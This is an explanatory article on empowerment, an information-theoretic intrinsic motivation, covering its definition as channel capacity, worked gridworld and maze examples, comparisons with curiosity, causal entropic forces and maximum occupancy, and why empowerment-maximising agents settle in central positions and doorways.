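# How empowerment-maximising agents behave and why they seek positions with many controllable options

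## What empowerment is and what it means to maximise it

Empowerment measures how much an agent's possible actions can change what the agent will later perceive. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot, or a marker moving around a simulated grid. The measure comes from information theory and gives each situation a value in bits. The value is zero when no action available to the agent would make a difference it could notice, and it rises with the number of distinct outcomes the agent could reliably bring about.

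Researchers mostly use empowerment as an intrinsic motivation, a reward that comes from the agent's own situation or learning rather than from an external task. Empowerment rewards an agent for being in a position with many controllable options, whereas other intrinsic motivations, such as artificial curiosity, reward it for learning. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years, that an agent with high empowerment where it stands has, by this measure, no particular reason to explore, even if it knows little about its surroundings.

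The idea dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that designers of adaptive systems have to write a new utility function (a rule that scores situations as better or worse) for every system and task. They wanted one function that would suit any creature or machine, and that an individual could work out from its immediate surroundings. Part of their inspiration was the board game Othello, where players do well to seek mobility, the number of moves open to them. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by the same researchers that year, adds the examples of sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social rank and the money in a person's bank account. These examples differ widely, but having more of any of them lets an individual do more things. Klyubin and colleagues sum up the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

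The same advice applies to a goalkeeper facing a penalty. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, point out that a keeper who knows nothing about the kicker stands in the middle of the goal because he can reach either side from there.

### From counting moves to measuring control

Counting legal moves is a good guide in Othello, but not in most other settings, where different actions can lead to the same result and one action can lead to different results on different occasions. Whether two results count as the same also depends on the observer. Klyubin and colleagues observe that turning a book's page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page visible, but the two movements feel different to the person making them. They therefore count only differences that reach the agent's own sensors. If a person can make a neuron fire but never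 perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, that control does not count.

Empowerment measures an agent's control by treating its actions as signals. At each time step the agent takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and the agent's sensors deliver a reading. The action is the message sent, the later reading is the message received, and the world is the channel, which may be noisy. The agent has more control when more of the message gets through.

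Mutual information is the standard measure of how much gets through. It is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another, on average. With A for the action and S for the later sensor reading:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S), the entropy of S, is the uncertainty about the reading before the agent's action is known. With eight equally likely readings, it is 3 bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. So the mutual information is large when the readings vary a lot and the actions account for the variation. The results of a fair roulette wheel vary a lot, but knowing how the croupier spins it doesn't help predict where the ball will land, so the two terms cancel and the croupier has no control over the result.

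Mutual information depends on how often the agent uses each action, so an agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing, whatever its options. Empowerment is meant to measure what the agent *could* do, so Klyubin and colleagues take the largest mutual information that any choice of action frequencies can produce. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. It depends only on the channel, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads to each reading.

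For an agent in state s that can take any sequence of n actions, written Aⁿ, and then reads its sensors, empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ | s)

where p(aⁿ) gives a probability to every possible sequence. The number n is the horizon, the number of steps ahead at which the effects of actions count. Jung and colleagues offer a handy gloss: empowerment is the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states that the agent can induce. One more bit means twice as many.

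*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) illustrates the quantities with a line of three cells, probably the smallest interesting example. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it sees where it is. From the middle cell, the three actions have three different results, so empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. At either end, one of the moves runs into the wall and has the same result as staying, so only two results remain and empowerment falls to 1 bit.

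### The open grid

Salge and colleagues derive the general rule behind that calculation. In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach. Knowing the sequence settles the result, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains to maximise. Entropy is largest when all the possible values are equally likely, which the agent can always arrange by picking one sequence for each reachable reading and using those sequences equally often. With k distinguishable readings within reach, the maximum entropy is log₂ k.

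Klyubin and colleagues apply the rule to an infinite square grid. The agent can move in four directions or stand still, and a sensor reports its position. Because it can stand still, it can finish n steps later on any cell up to n steps away: the starting cell, the 4 cells one step away, the 8 cells two steps away, and so on up to the 4n cells at distance n. The total is 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

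| Steps | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 |

Going from five steps to ten increases the number of sequences from about three thousand to nearly ten million but adds less than 2 bits of empowerment, because most of the extra sequences are other ways of reaching the same cells.

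For the same reason, an agent that picked its moves at random would fall short of the capacity. In the two-step case, five of the 25 sequences bring the agent back to its starting cell, while only one takes it two cells north. Some final positions are therefore more likely than others, and they carry 3.54 bits. To get the full 3.70, the agent would have to favour the sequences that lead to the less likely cells until all 13 were equally likely.

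Every cell of this grid has the same empowerment, so an agent seeking high empowerment has no reason to prefer one cell to another. The empowerment landscape, which maps each state to its empowerment, is flat. It varies only when something makes the environment uneven, such as the walls of a maze.

### When outcomes are uncertain

When outcomes depend on chance, the second term of the formula is no longer zero. Suppose the agent in Capdepuy's line of three cells is at one of the two ends, with equal probability, and cannot tell which. Going left then puts it in the left or the middle cell, staying leaves it in the left or the right cell, and going right puts it in the middle or the right cell, with even odds in each case. If it uses the three actions equally often, all three cells are equally likely and H(S) is 1.58 bits. But knowing the action still leaves two equally likely cells, which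 is 1 bit of uncertainty. The agent's control is the difference, 0.58 bits.

Here the symmetry makes the best action frequencies obvious. They usually aren't, so researchers find them with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It typically starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then scores each sequence by how much its outcomes differ from the average outcomes over all sequences. Next, it raises the probability of high-scoring sequences, lowers that of the others and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It repeats the scoring and updating until the capacity estimate changes by less than some small amount.

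This works well on small problems, but it requires the outcome probabilities of every action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent that compares places must also repeat the whole calculation for each one. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that the exact method is infeasible in large, high-dimensional worlds, which is why newer work relies on learned estimates.

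### Having control and exerting it

By design, the definition does not specify what the agent actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed, leaving only the "empty shell" of its body. Empowerment is a property of that shell and its surroundings. The action frequencies that achieve the capacity are part of calculating empowerment, and Salge and colleagues state that they differ from the ones an empowerment-driven agent follows. More recent papers have coined phrases to distinguish the two. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the behaviour that achieves the capacity "a device for scoring the state", and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls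 it a "probing policy".

The confusion is understandable, because both 2005 papers describe the maximising distribution as the one an agent should follow to inject the most information into its sensors. That is true, but staying empowered requires different behaviour. In the middle of the three-cell line, an agent achieves the capacity by choosing left, stay and right one third of the time each. An agent that kept acting this way would spend much of its time at the ends, where it has only 1 bit of empowerment. To keep its 1.58 bits, it has to choose stay every time. Its actions then never vary, so they transmit no information.

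Potential empowerment is a property of a state, and measures the most control an agent could exert from there. Effective empowerment is the control the agent exerts from that state under a particular set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, trace the distinction to Capdepuy and explain it with a hiker. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there, with many trails leading down, is in control, and actively exerts control by setting off down one trail or another. "Empowerment" on its own normally means potential empowerment.

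Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, which is its maximum. In the two-step grid, random moves have an effective empowerment of 3.54 bits, while the potential empowerment is 3.70 bits. Any set of policies therefore gives a lower bound on how much control a state offers, and better policies tighten the bound.

The phrase "maximising empowerment" is ambiguous. Empowerment is already a maximum, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so there is literally nothing left to optimise. Researchers can instead train behaviour to approach the capacity of a state, or to visit states whose capacity is high, and that paper uses the phrase for training that does both. An agent trained only to approach the capacity spreads out in all directions from its starting point, while one trained to visit high-capacity states heads for a good position and tends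 to stay there. Most work on where "empowerment-maximising agents" go uses the term in the second sense.

### Choosing an action

An agent can raise its empowerment by moving somewhere better or by changing its own sensors and actuators. Klyubin and colleagues consider both, and their experiments in that paper use artificial evolution to change the sensors and actuators. For an agent with a fixed body, the literature has two main decision rules.

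In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues apply the greedy rule one move at a time. For each available action, the agent computes the n-step empowerment of each state that could come next. It averages these values, weighted by how likely each state is, and takes the action with the highest average. With a horizon of 10, the agent looks 11 steps ahead, one for the action and 10 for the empowerment of the state that follows. It has no plan beyond that, so any longer pattern in its behaviour must come from a series of local choices.

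The other rule treats empowerment as a running reward. The agent picks the policy that maximises the expected value of

E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later states count for less. Both of the 2026 papers by Ji and colleagues define their objective this way. It has the advantage that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains agents to collect reward over time, can take it over without alteration once there is some estimate of E.

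The two rules can disagree when the way to a better state leads through a worse one. Suppose an agent is in a room worth 3 bits, and a corridor of two steps, each worth 2 bits, leads to a hall worth 5 bits. A greedy agent compares the room with the corridor and stays. With γ = 0.9, an agent that sums discounted empowerment from its next state onwards gets 30 for staying and 44.3 for going to the hall and remaining there, so it goes. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 6 and 5.5, so it also stays. The horizon n and the discount γ therefore control separately how far ahead the agent looks. The horizon determines which options count towards a state's value, while γ determines how long the agent will accept poor states to reach a good one.

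### Fixed plans and reactive policies

The 2005 definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and observes nothing until the end. Klyubin and colleagues describe the actions as selected "blindly". Real agents observe their surroundings as they act, and the closed-loop version of empowerment lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far.

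How much an agent gains by observing its surroundings before it acts depends on how much chance is involved. Suppose a stairwell lamp has two switches and is lit whenever they are in different positions. Somebody else sets one switch at random just before the agent's last move, which is to set the other. If the agent has to choose its switch's position beforehand, the lamp will be on half the time whichever position it chooses, so it has 0 bits of control over the light. If it can see the other switch first, it can choose whether the lamp is on or off, which gives it 1 bit. Capdepuy does the same calculation for a logic gate, comparing an agent that knows the state of its surroundings before it acts with one that doesn't.

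Feedback makes control harder to measure. Once an agent reacts to what it sees, its actions will correlate with its sensor readings for reasons unrelated to control. For example, people who put up umbrellas at the first drops do not cause the rain that follows, although their actions predict it quite well. Ordinary mutual information would count this correlation as control over the weather. Capdepuy instead uses directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. At each step, it counts only the information that the actions so far provide about the next reading beyond what the earlier readings already provided. Without feedback, it equals ordinary mutual information. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of directed information.

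In 2013 Salge and colleagues guessed that closing the loop would change little in most scenarios and require much more computation. Some current work, including *Multi-Agent Empowerment*, still uses open-loop action sequences. In the two papers by Ji and colleagues, the agent instead sends the label of a skill, which is a complete reactive policy. A state then has high empowerment if many skills that start there lead to recognisably different futures. The papers also replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time whose typical length depends on the discount factor.

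Such choices affect the values, so results from different papers can't be compared directly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop definition that counts the agent's whole path as the outcome, while the 2005 definition counts only the last reading. Their value is never lower than the open-loop one, and in a deterministic world it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. On the open grid, each of the 3,125 five-step sequences traces a different path, so a cell with an empowerment of 5.93 bits based on the agent's final position has 11.61 bits under their definition.

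## Which options count

An agent can have many actions, or face many possible futures, and still have no empowerment. This is because empowerment depends on the mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting states, H(S) − H(S | A). The first term measures how varied the resulting states are, and the second subtracts the variety that the agent's actions don't explain. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes the two ingredients as the diversity of the states an agent can reach and its certainty about where it is going.

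Some invented machines show how the terms combine. On each one, the agent presses one button and sees one result. The figures are calculated from the formula, using the button frequencies that give the largest difference.

| Machine | H(S) | H(S \| A) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, four different results | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Four buttons, only two different results | 1 | 0 | 1 |
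| Lottery machine: four buttons, each giving one of 100 results at random | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |
| Two buttons that each work 90% of the time and otherwise give the other's result | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The lottery machine has by far the most varied future, but it is worthless to the agent because pressing a different button would not change the odds. Having several buttons that do the same thing doesn't help either. In an extreme case given by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent has a hundred actions but no control at all, because every action has the same perceived result.

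An empowerment-maximising agent values unreliable options, but it discounts them to the extent that their outcomes can be confused with those of other options. Having more options can make up for this discount. Suppose a machine has four buttons that each fail 10% of the time, giving one of the other three results at random. It offers 1.37 bits of empowerment, more than the 1 bit from a machine with two perfect buttons. The four buttons would have to fail about 19% of the time for the two machines to be equal.

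The same quantity also measures how well the result identifies the action. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes it as the variety of the actions minus the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the result. With four buttons, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which one the agent pressed. If there are two results and each can come from two buttons, seeing the result leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the difference is again 1 bit. A number from the lottery machine gives no information about which button the agent pressed, so the difference is 0 bits.

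Acting randomly doesn't create extra options. Suppose an agent has a machine with two reliable buttons, and it gains a third that triggers one of the first two at random. The agent's empowerment stays at 1 bit, which it would achieve by never using the new button. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves the general point for whole policies. A policy that acts randomly only produces a blend of the outcomes of deterministic policies, so the best set of policies for exerting control contains no random ones.

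Empowerment also doesn't depend on how important the results of an agent's actions are, or how far apart they are. Four buttons that each turn a lamp a different colour give 2 bits, and so would four buttons that each sent the agent to a different continent. Ji and colleagues make this explicit for skills. The relevant distance between two skills is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, rather than the physical distance between the places the skills lead to. Salge and colleagues note that without noise, two action sequences ending in neighbouring cells count as much as two ending far apart. With a little noise, the distant pair counts for more, because the results of the neighbouring sequences start to overlap.

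### What the agent can perceive

Klyubin and colleagues showed in 2005 how much an agent's sensors matter by putting a box on their infinite grid. They calculated the agent's five-step empowerment in every cell around the box. In some versions the box was fixed, and an agent that tried to enter its cell stayed where it was. In others, the agent could enter the cell, pushing the box ahead of it. The sensor reported either the agent's position alone or both positions.

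| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot see the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Agent sees the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

The baseline of 5.93 bits corresponds to the 61 cells that an agent can reach in five steps on an empty grid. An agent right beside a fixed box can reach only 58 cells, or 5.86 bits. It cannot enter the box's cell, and it cannot reach the two furthest cells straight behind the box because the detour takes two extra steps. Seeing the box does not change this figure, since the box never moves and the blocked moves already affect where the agent ends up.

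A pushable box doesn't stop the agent from reaching any of the 61 cells. But if the agent sees the box, the same final cell can count as several outcomes, one for each place the box could end up. From a cell beside the box, for example, the agent can end up back where it started with the box in its original place, one cell further away or two cells further away. The highest empowerment, 7.79 bits, corresponds to about 220 combinations of agent and box positions.

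If the agent can't see the pushable box, these extra combinations no longer count, and the empowerment landscape is as flat as if there were no box. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent can bring about the same states of the world whether or not it sees the box, and that only its ability to tell them apart changes.

An empowerment-maximising agent would therefore approach a box that it could push and see, keep away from a fixed one, and ignore a pushable one that it couldn't see. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment landscapes and did not run a moving agent, but these preferences follow directly from the values. They apply only near the box. More than five cells away, empowerment is 5.93 bits in every version, so an agent whose calculation never reached the box would have no reason to move towards or away from it.

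Choosing an agent's sensors is a way of choosing what it will try to control. Salge and colleagues suggest giving an agent only a location sensor to make it concentrate on changing its location. But an agent can sense too much. If it could also sense every action it had taken, each sequence of actions would give a different reading. Every cell would then have the same empowerment, with or without a box, and the agent would have no preferences left. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which every situation looks the same to an all-knowing and all-powerful agent.

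*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that can write symbols in a notebook and read them later. Each symbol is a reliable and visible effect of an action, so a robot rewarded for producing such effects might learn to fill the notebook with random symbols.

### Mobility, entropy and curiosity

Several other drives look similar to empowerment, and some lead to the same behaviour in simple settings. The behaviour differs when actions are redundant, results are random, or there is nothing left to learn.

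Mobility is the number of available moves. In Othello, every legal move puts a disc on a different square, so mobility and one-step empowerment rank positions identically if the result is measured before the opponent replies. The two measures can differ when several moves have the same result. For example, an agent maximising empowerment would choose a machine with three buttons and three results (1.58 bits) over one with four buttons and two results (1 bit), while an agent maximising mobility would choose the one with more buttons. On the grid, the agent always has five actions, even when a fixed box stops one of them from working, so mobility would give it no reason to avoid the box.

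An agent that maximises state entropy tries to spread its time as evenly as possible over many states. This objective keeps the first term of the empowerment formula and drops the second, so variety produced by chance counts as much as variety produced by the agent. Such an agent would play the lottery machine all day if each number counted as a different state.

The two drives differ even when chance plays no part, because state entropy depends on where the agent goes over time. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent can have many states within reach while staying in a small area. On the line of three cells from the previous section, an agent maximising state entropy would spend a third of its time in each cell, while an empowerment-maximising agent would stay in the middle.

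Curiosity and novelty rewards depend on the agent's experience. A simple form of curiosity rewards the agent for prediction errors, so more surprising results earn more reward. Novelty rewards favour states the agent has rarely or never seen. Both can trap an agent in front of a source of random noise, such as a television showing static, because the picture is always new and never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Empowerment doesn't have this problem because the agent can't control the static.

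*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that an empowerment-driven agent can get stuck on a controllable object with many states, such as a switch with many settings. In a room with a television showing static and a familiar mixing desk, an agent rewarded for prediction errors will watch the television, while an empowerment-maximising agent will stay at the desk. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions would lose interest in both. Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, as Salge and colleagues describe it, is closer to this last agent, because it avoids both what is fully predictable and what is random.

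Predictability without control does not increase an agent's empowerment. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) lists empowerment alongside another intrinsic motivation called predictive information, which is the information that the past provides about the future. A station clock provides a lot of predictive information because its hands move through many positions and each position predicts the next, but a passenger who can't move the hands has no empowerment over them.

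### Causal entropic forces

A closer relative comes from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that intelligent-looking behaviour could arise if a force pushed physical systems towards states with more varied futures. They consider all the paths that a system could take from its present state X over the next τ seconds. The entropy of those paths, S꜀(X, τ), is high when there are many of them and none is much more likely than the others. The force is

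F = T꜀ ∇S꜀(X, τ)

where ∇ indicates the direction in which the path entropy rises fastest and T꜀ sets the strength of the push.

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a heat source gives the system random kicks. The calculation measures how diverse the paths following each possible kick are, and the force is an average of the kicks, weighted towards those that lead to more diverse paths. This force pushes a particle in a box to the centre, the point furthest from the walls. In another simulation, a large disc cannot fit into a tube containing a small one. The force on the large disc makes it knock a second small disc into the tube, which frees the first. Wissner-Gross and Freer liken this to the tool-use puzzles that researchers give to crows and chimpanzees.

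Both results look like things an empowerment-maximising agent might do. Kiefer cites earlier work showing that a generalised version of empowerment, in which the agent acts only at the first time step, formally corresponds to a controlled or "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing. Salge and colleagues see causal entropic forcing as a possible physical forerunner of empowerment, but say this depends on deriving a broader principle of maximum entropy production from basic physics, which nobody had managed to do.

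Path entropy, unlike empowerment, contains no variable for the agent's actions, so it includes variety that the agent cannot control. If one half of a room shook its occupants at random, the shaking would make their possible paths more varied but their actions less effective. A causal entropic force could therefore pull a particle into the shaking half, while an empowerment-maximising agent would prefer the quiet half. This conflict does not arise in the published simulations, because the heat source has the same temperature everywhere. The random kicks in those simulations stand in for actions an agent might choose.

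Empowerment and causal entropic force disagree in the opposite way when nothing is random. Wissner-Gross and Freer state that their force vanishes when the system and its environment are both deterministic, because each starting state then has only one path and the path entropy is zero everywhere. Empowerment still varies, because the environment's deterministic rules don't fix which action the agent takes. On a deterministic grid, an empowerment-maximising agent would move away from a fixed box, but the box would exert no causal entropic force.

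Unlike path entropy, empowerment depends on what the agent can perceive. Path entropy covers all the moving parts of the system, whether or not anything senses them. Given some random motion, a pushable box that the agent couldn't see would still add to the variety of paths, but it would add nothing to empowerment.

### Occupying paths

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, go further and make variety of behaviour the goal. Their maximum occupancy principle, published in a journal in 2024, rewards an agent for taking unlikely actions and arriving in unlikely states. The value of a state is the expected sum, over all future steps t, of

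γᵗ [αH(A | sₜ) + βH(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

where γ is the discount factor, H(A | sₜ) is the variety of the agent's own actions in its current state, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the uncertainty about the next state after the action. The weights α and β set the importance of each.

Empowerment subtracts the last term, but here it is added, so an agent with β above zero is rewarded for results that it cannot predict. The other term measures how much the agent's actions actually vary, so an occupancy-maximising agent has to keep using its options, whereas an empowerment-maximising agent can keep them open without using them.

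The plus sign means that random places can attract the agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent used energy at every step and died if it ran out. In one room, every action moved it to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a larger β spent more time in this noisy room, while those with a larger γ spent less, because they gave more weight to a future in which they might fail to reach food. An agent maximising one-step empowerment would favour the other three rooms, because its empowerment in the noisy room is zero: its choice of action there has no effect on where it is likely to move.

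In a deterministic world the last term disappears, but the two drives still differ when some actions are redundant. The occupancy-maximising agent prefers the machine with four buttons and two results to the one with three buttons and three results, as it would if it were maximising mobility. It can get 2 bits of variety from each press instead of 1.58, even though half of the four buttons are duplicates.

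Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran an empowerment-maximising agent in the four-room world without the noise, using the greedy rule with a horizon of five steps. The agent settled in the middle of a room, where it could reach many cells. When its energy was low, it went to the food and then returned, and it repeated this cycle indefinitely. The occupancy-maximising agent stored up energy and visited all four rooms. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, report the same contrast in a grid world and in a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart. The empowerment-maximising agents kept to a relatively small set of states and actions, while the occupancy-maximising agents explored the grid and made the pole "dance".

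Proponents of path occupancy made these comparisons, using only two simple environments. They treat the empowerment agent's repetitive behaviour as a shortcoming, which it is if the goal is to imitate the liveliness of animals. But the behaviour is expected under the definition of empowerment, since an agent already in the best position it can find gains nothing by leaving.

When the occupancy-maximising agent's energy ran low, it went straight to the food with little or no variation, because dying would have ended its ability to vary its actions. Kiefer argues that its apparently purposeful behaviour depends on this built-in "survival instinct".

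## Why these agents move to central places and doorways

The empowerment-maximising agent in the four-room world settled in the middle of a room, where it could reach many cells. Klyubin and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 2005, when they calculated the empowerment of every cell in a ten-by-ten maze with walls between some cells. The agent had the same moves and position sensor as on the open grid, and moving into a wall had no effect. Nothing was random, so a cell's empowerment was again the logarithm of the number of cells the agent could reach from it. The last column of the table converts the published values back into numbers of cells.

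| Horizon (steps) | Empowerment, lowest to highest (bits) | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 to 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

With a horizon of one step, an agent's empowerment depends only on the walls right next to it. In a dead end it can only stay or go back, while in the open it can end up in any of five cells. With a horizon of ten steps, empowerment also depends on the layout of the wider neighbourhood, and the agent can reach nearly four times as many cells from the best position as from the worst.

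An agent that might have to go anywhere in the maze would do best to wait in the cell with the shortest average distance to all the others. Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's average distance, which ranged from roughly 6 to 16 steps, with its ten-step empowerment. Cells with higher empowerment tended to be closer to all the others, although the correlation was rough. It is still useful because an agent can work out its empowerment from the area within ten steps, whereas average distance depends on the whole maze.

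The two quantities are related because both depend on how many cells are within reach. Let N be the number of cells in the maze and Nₙ the number within n steps of the agent, including its own cell. Then

average distance = (1 − N₀/N) + (1 − N₁/N) + (1 − N₂/N) + …

Each term is the share of the maze still out of reach after n steps. A cell three steps away is out of reach at 0, 1 and 2 steps, so it adds to the sum three times. The n-step empowerment, log₂ Nₙ, depends on only one of these terms. If the agent can reach more cells from one position than from another at every horizon, the first position also has the shorter average distance. But if the agent can reach more cells from the first position only at the horizon it uses, that position's average distance may be longer.

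### Networks of states

In graph theory, a node's closeness centrality is one divided by its average distance to all the other nodes in the network. *On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compared this measure with empowerment in two large networks.

The first network represented the infinite grid with a pushable box that the agent can see. Each node was a state of the world, made up of the positions of the agent and the box, and each link was an action. To get a finite network, Anthony and colleagues started the agent on top of the box and followed every possible sequence of 30 actions, which led to 419,121 states. For the states with the box in its original place, they compared closeness centrality with 3-, 5- and 7-step empowerment. When the box was within reach, both measures rose as the agent got closer to it. When it was out of reach, empowerment was constant,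 but closeness centrality still varied.

Anthony and colleagues call the correlation very strong, but some of it may come from how they built the network. They grew it outwards from the box, and states near the starting point of such a network are close to the others whatever the world contains. For example, every cell on an infinite empty grid has the same empowerment, but if the network included only the cells within 30 steps of a starting cell, the starting cell would have the highest closeness centrality. Anthony and colleagues found that stopping at 20 or 25 steps made little difference, but these smaller networks grew from the same starting point.

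The agent's empowerment was highest at its starting position on top of the box, where it could step down on any side and begin pushing. Once it had stepped down, it could never get back up. The state with the highest empowerment can therefore be one that the agent has no way to reach.

The second network had 400,000 nodes and was scale-free, meaning that a few nodes had many links and most had few, as on the World Wide Web. Anthony and colleagues added the nodes one at a time, linking each to three existing ones and favouring those that already had many links. Empowerment again correlated with closeness centrality. But when the horizon was too long, the agent could reach nearly the whole network from anywhere, so almost all nodes had the same empowerment.

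Clements (2019), in *Empowerment and Relevant Goal Information as Alternatives to Graph-Theoretic Centrality*, compared empowerment with centrality on a real street map of Soho in London. Earlier brain-imaging research had found that activity in part of the hippocampus followed changes in the centrality of people's position as they navigated a virtual Soho. Clements found that empowerment in the street network correlated with closeness centrality and with degree centrality (the number of links a node has). He sees this as preliminary evidence that people navigate by maximising empowerment.

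The evidence is indirect. Clements compared empowerment with centrality rather than with the brain recordings, and empowerment and brain activity can both correlate with centrality without correlating with each other. The correlation between empowerment and centrality was also weaker on the kind of map the brain researchers used, in which the nodes are streets rather than junctions.

These findings all concern particular worlds. In 2013, Salge and colleagues wrote that nobody had even a partial account of which worlds would show such a correlation. They suspected that it requires a world to be fairly similar throughout, because a local measure cannot reflect a distant region that works differently.

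### The middle of a room or the doorway

A doorway can be a better position than the middle of a room, but only for an agent that looks far enough ahead. Suppose two rooms, each five cells by five, are side by side, separated by a wall one cell thick with a single gap halfway along. The agent moves as it did in the maze. The table gives the number of cells it can reach.

| Horizon (steps) | From the middle of a room | From the doorway |
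|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 22 | 19 |
| 4 | 27 | 29 |
| 5 | 30 | 39 |
| 7 | 40 | 51 |
| 10 | 51 | 51 |

For the first three steps, an agent can reach fewer cells from the doorway than from the middle of a room, because the wall on either side blocks its sideways moves. By the fourth step, an agent that started in the middle of a room has no new cells left to reach in that room, while one that started in the doorway is still spreading into both rooms. All 51 cells are within seven steps of the doorway, but reaching them all from the middle of a room takes ten.

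The average distance to all cells is 4.1 steps from the doorway and 4.8 from the middle of a room. So the doorway is more central by the usual standard, but an agent with a three-step horizon would still prefer the middle of a room.

### A centre among reachable futures

Counting cells works only if the world is deterministic and has separate states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji et al., October 2026) gives a more general result that also covers random outcomes and continuous spaces. It describes empowerment as the radius of the set of futures an agent can reach.

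A future, in this sense, is a probability distribution over where the agent will be, which researchers call an occupancy. Suppose the agent starts in a given state and follows one policy. Before each step, including the first, it stops with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.95, it takes 19 steps on average. The occupancy gives the probability that the agent stops in each state. Different policies lead to different occupancies, so the agent can achieve a set of occupancies from each starting state.

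To measure how far apart two occupancies are, Ji and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For occupancies p and q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)]

where the sum runs over all states s. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical. It is large when the agent often ends up in states under p that would be unlikely under q, so that seeing where it stopped is good evidence for p.

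The radius is easiest to picture with points on a map. The smallest circle that encloses all the points has its centre where the distance to the furthest point is as short as possible, and that distance is the radius. Ji and colleagues put occupancies in place of the points and divergence in place of distance. They prove that

E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p ‖ q)

where P(s) is the set of occupancies reachable from state s, and q is a possible centre. For each q, the formula finds the reachable occupancy that diverges most from it, and then it picks the q for which this largest divergence is smallest.

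Suppose an agent takes one step and has three actions that reliably lead to three different places. Each action gives an occupancy with all its probability on one place. The centre gives each place a probability of one third, and each occupancy has a divergence of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits from it, which is the radius. Now suppose each action works only 80% of the time and otherwise leads to one of the other two places with equal probability. The three occupancies are much more alike, so the radius shrinks to 0.66 bits.

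The radius equals the channel capacity because mutual information is the average divergence between each skill's occupancy and the blend of all the skills' occupancies. If one skill is further from the blend than the others, using it more often raises the average, but it also pulls the blend towards that skill. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm repeats this kind of adjustment. At the optimum, all the skills in use are equally far from the blend, and no reachable occupancy is further away. The blend is then the centre, and the shared divergence is the radius.

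Ji and colleagues conclude that high-empowerment states are central, but the centre in the formula is a distribution over future states, not a place where the agent could stand. Every state has such a centre, though the radius around it is small for a dead end. An empowerment-maximising agent looks for the state whose reachable futures have the largest radius. In an empty room that state is in the middle, but the theorem does not imply that empowerment and closeness centrality always rank states in the same order. The theorem rests on a standard result in information theory, that a channel's capacity equals its radius. Ji and colleagues extend earlier work that applied this result to the occupancies an agent can reach, and they separately derive a limited guarantee about later tasks.

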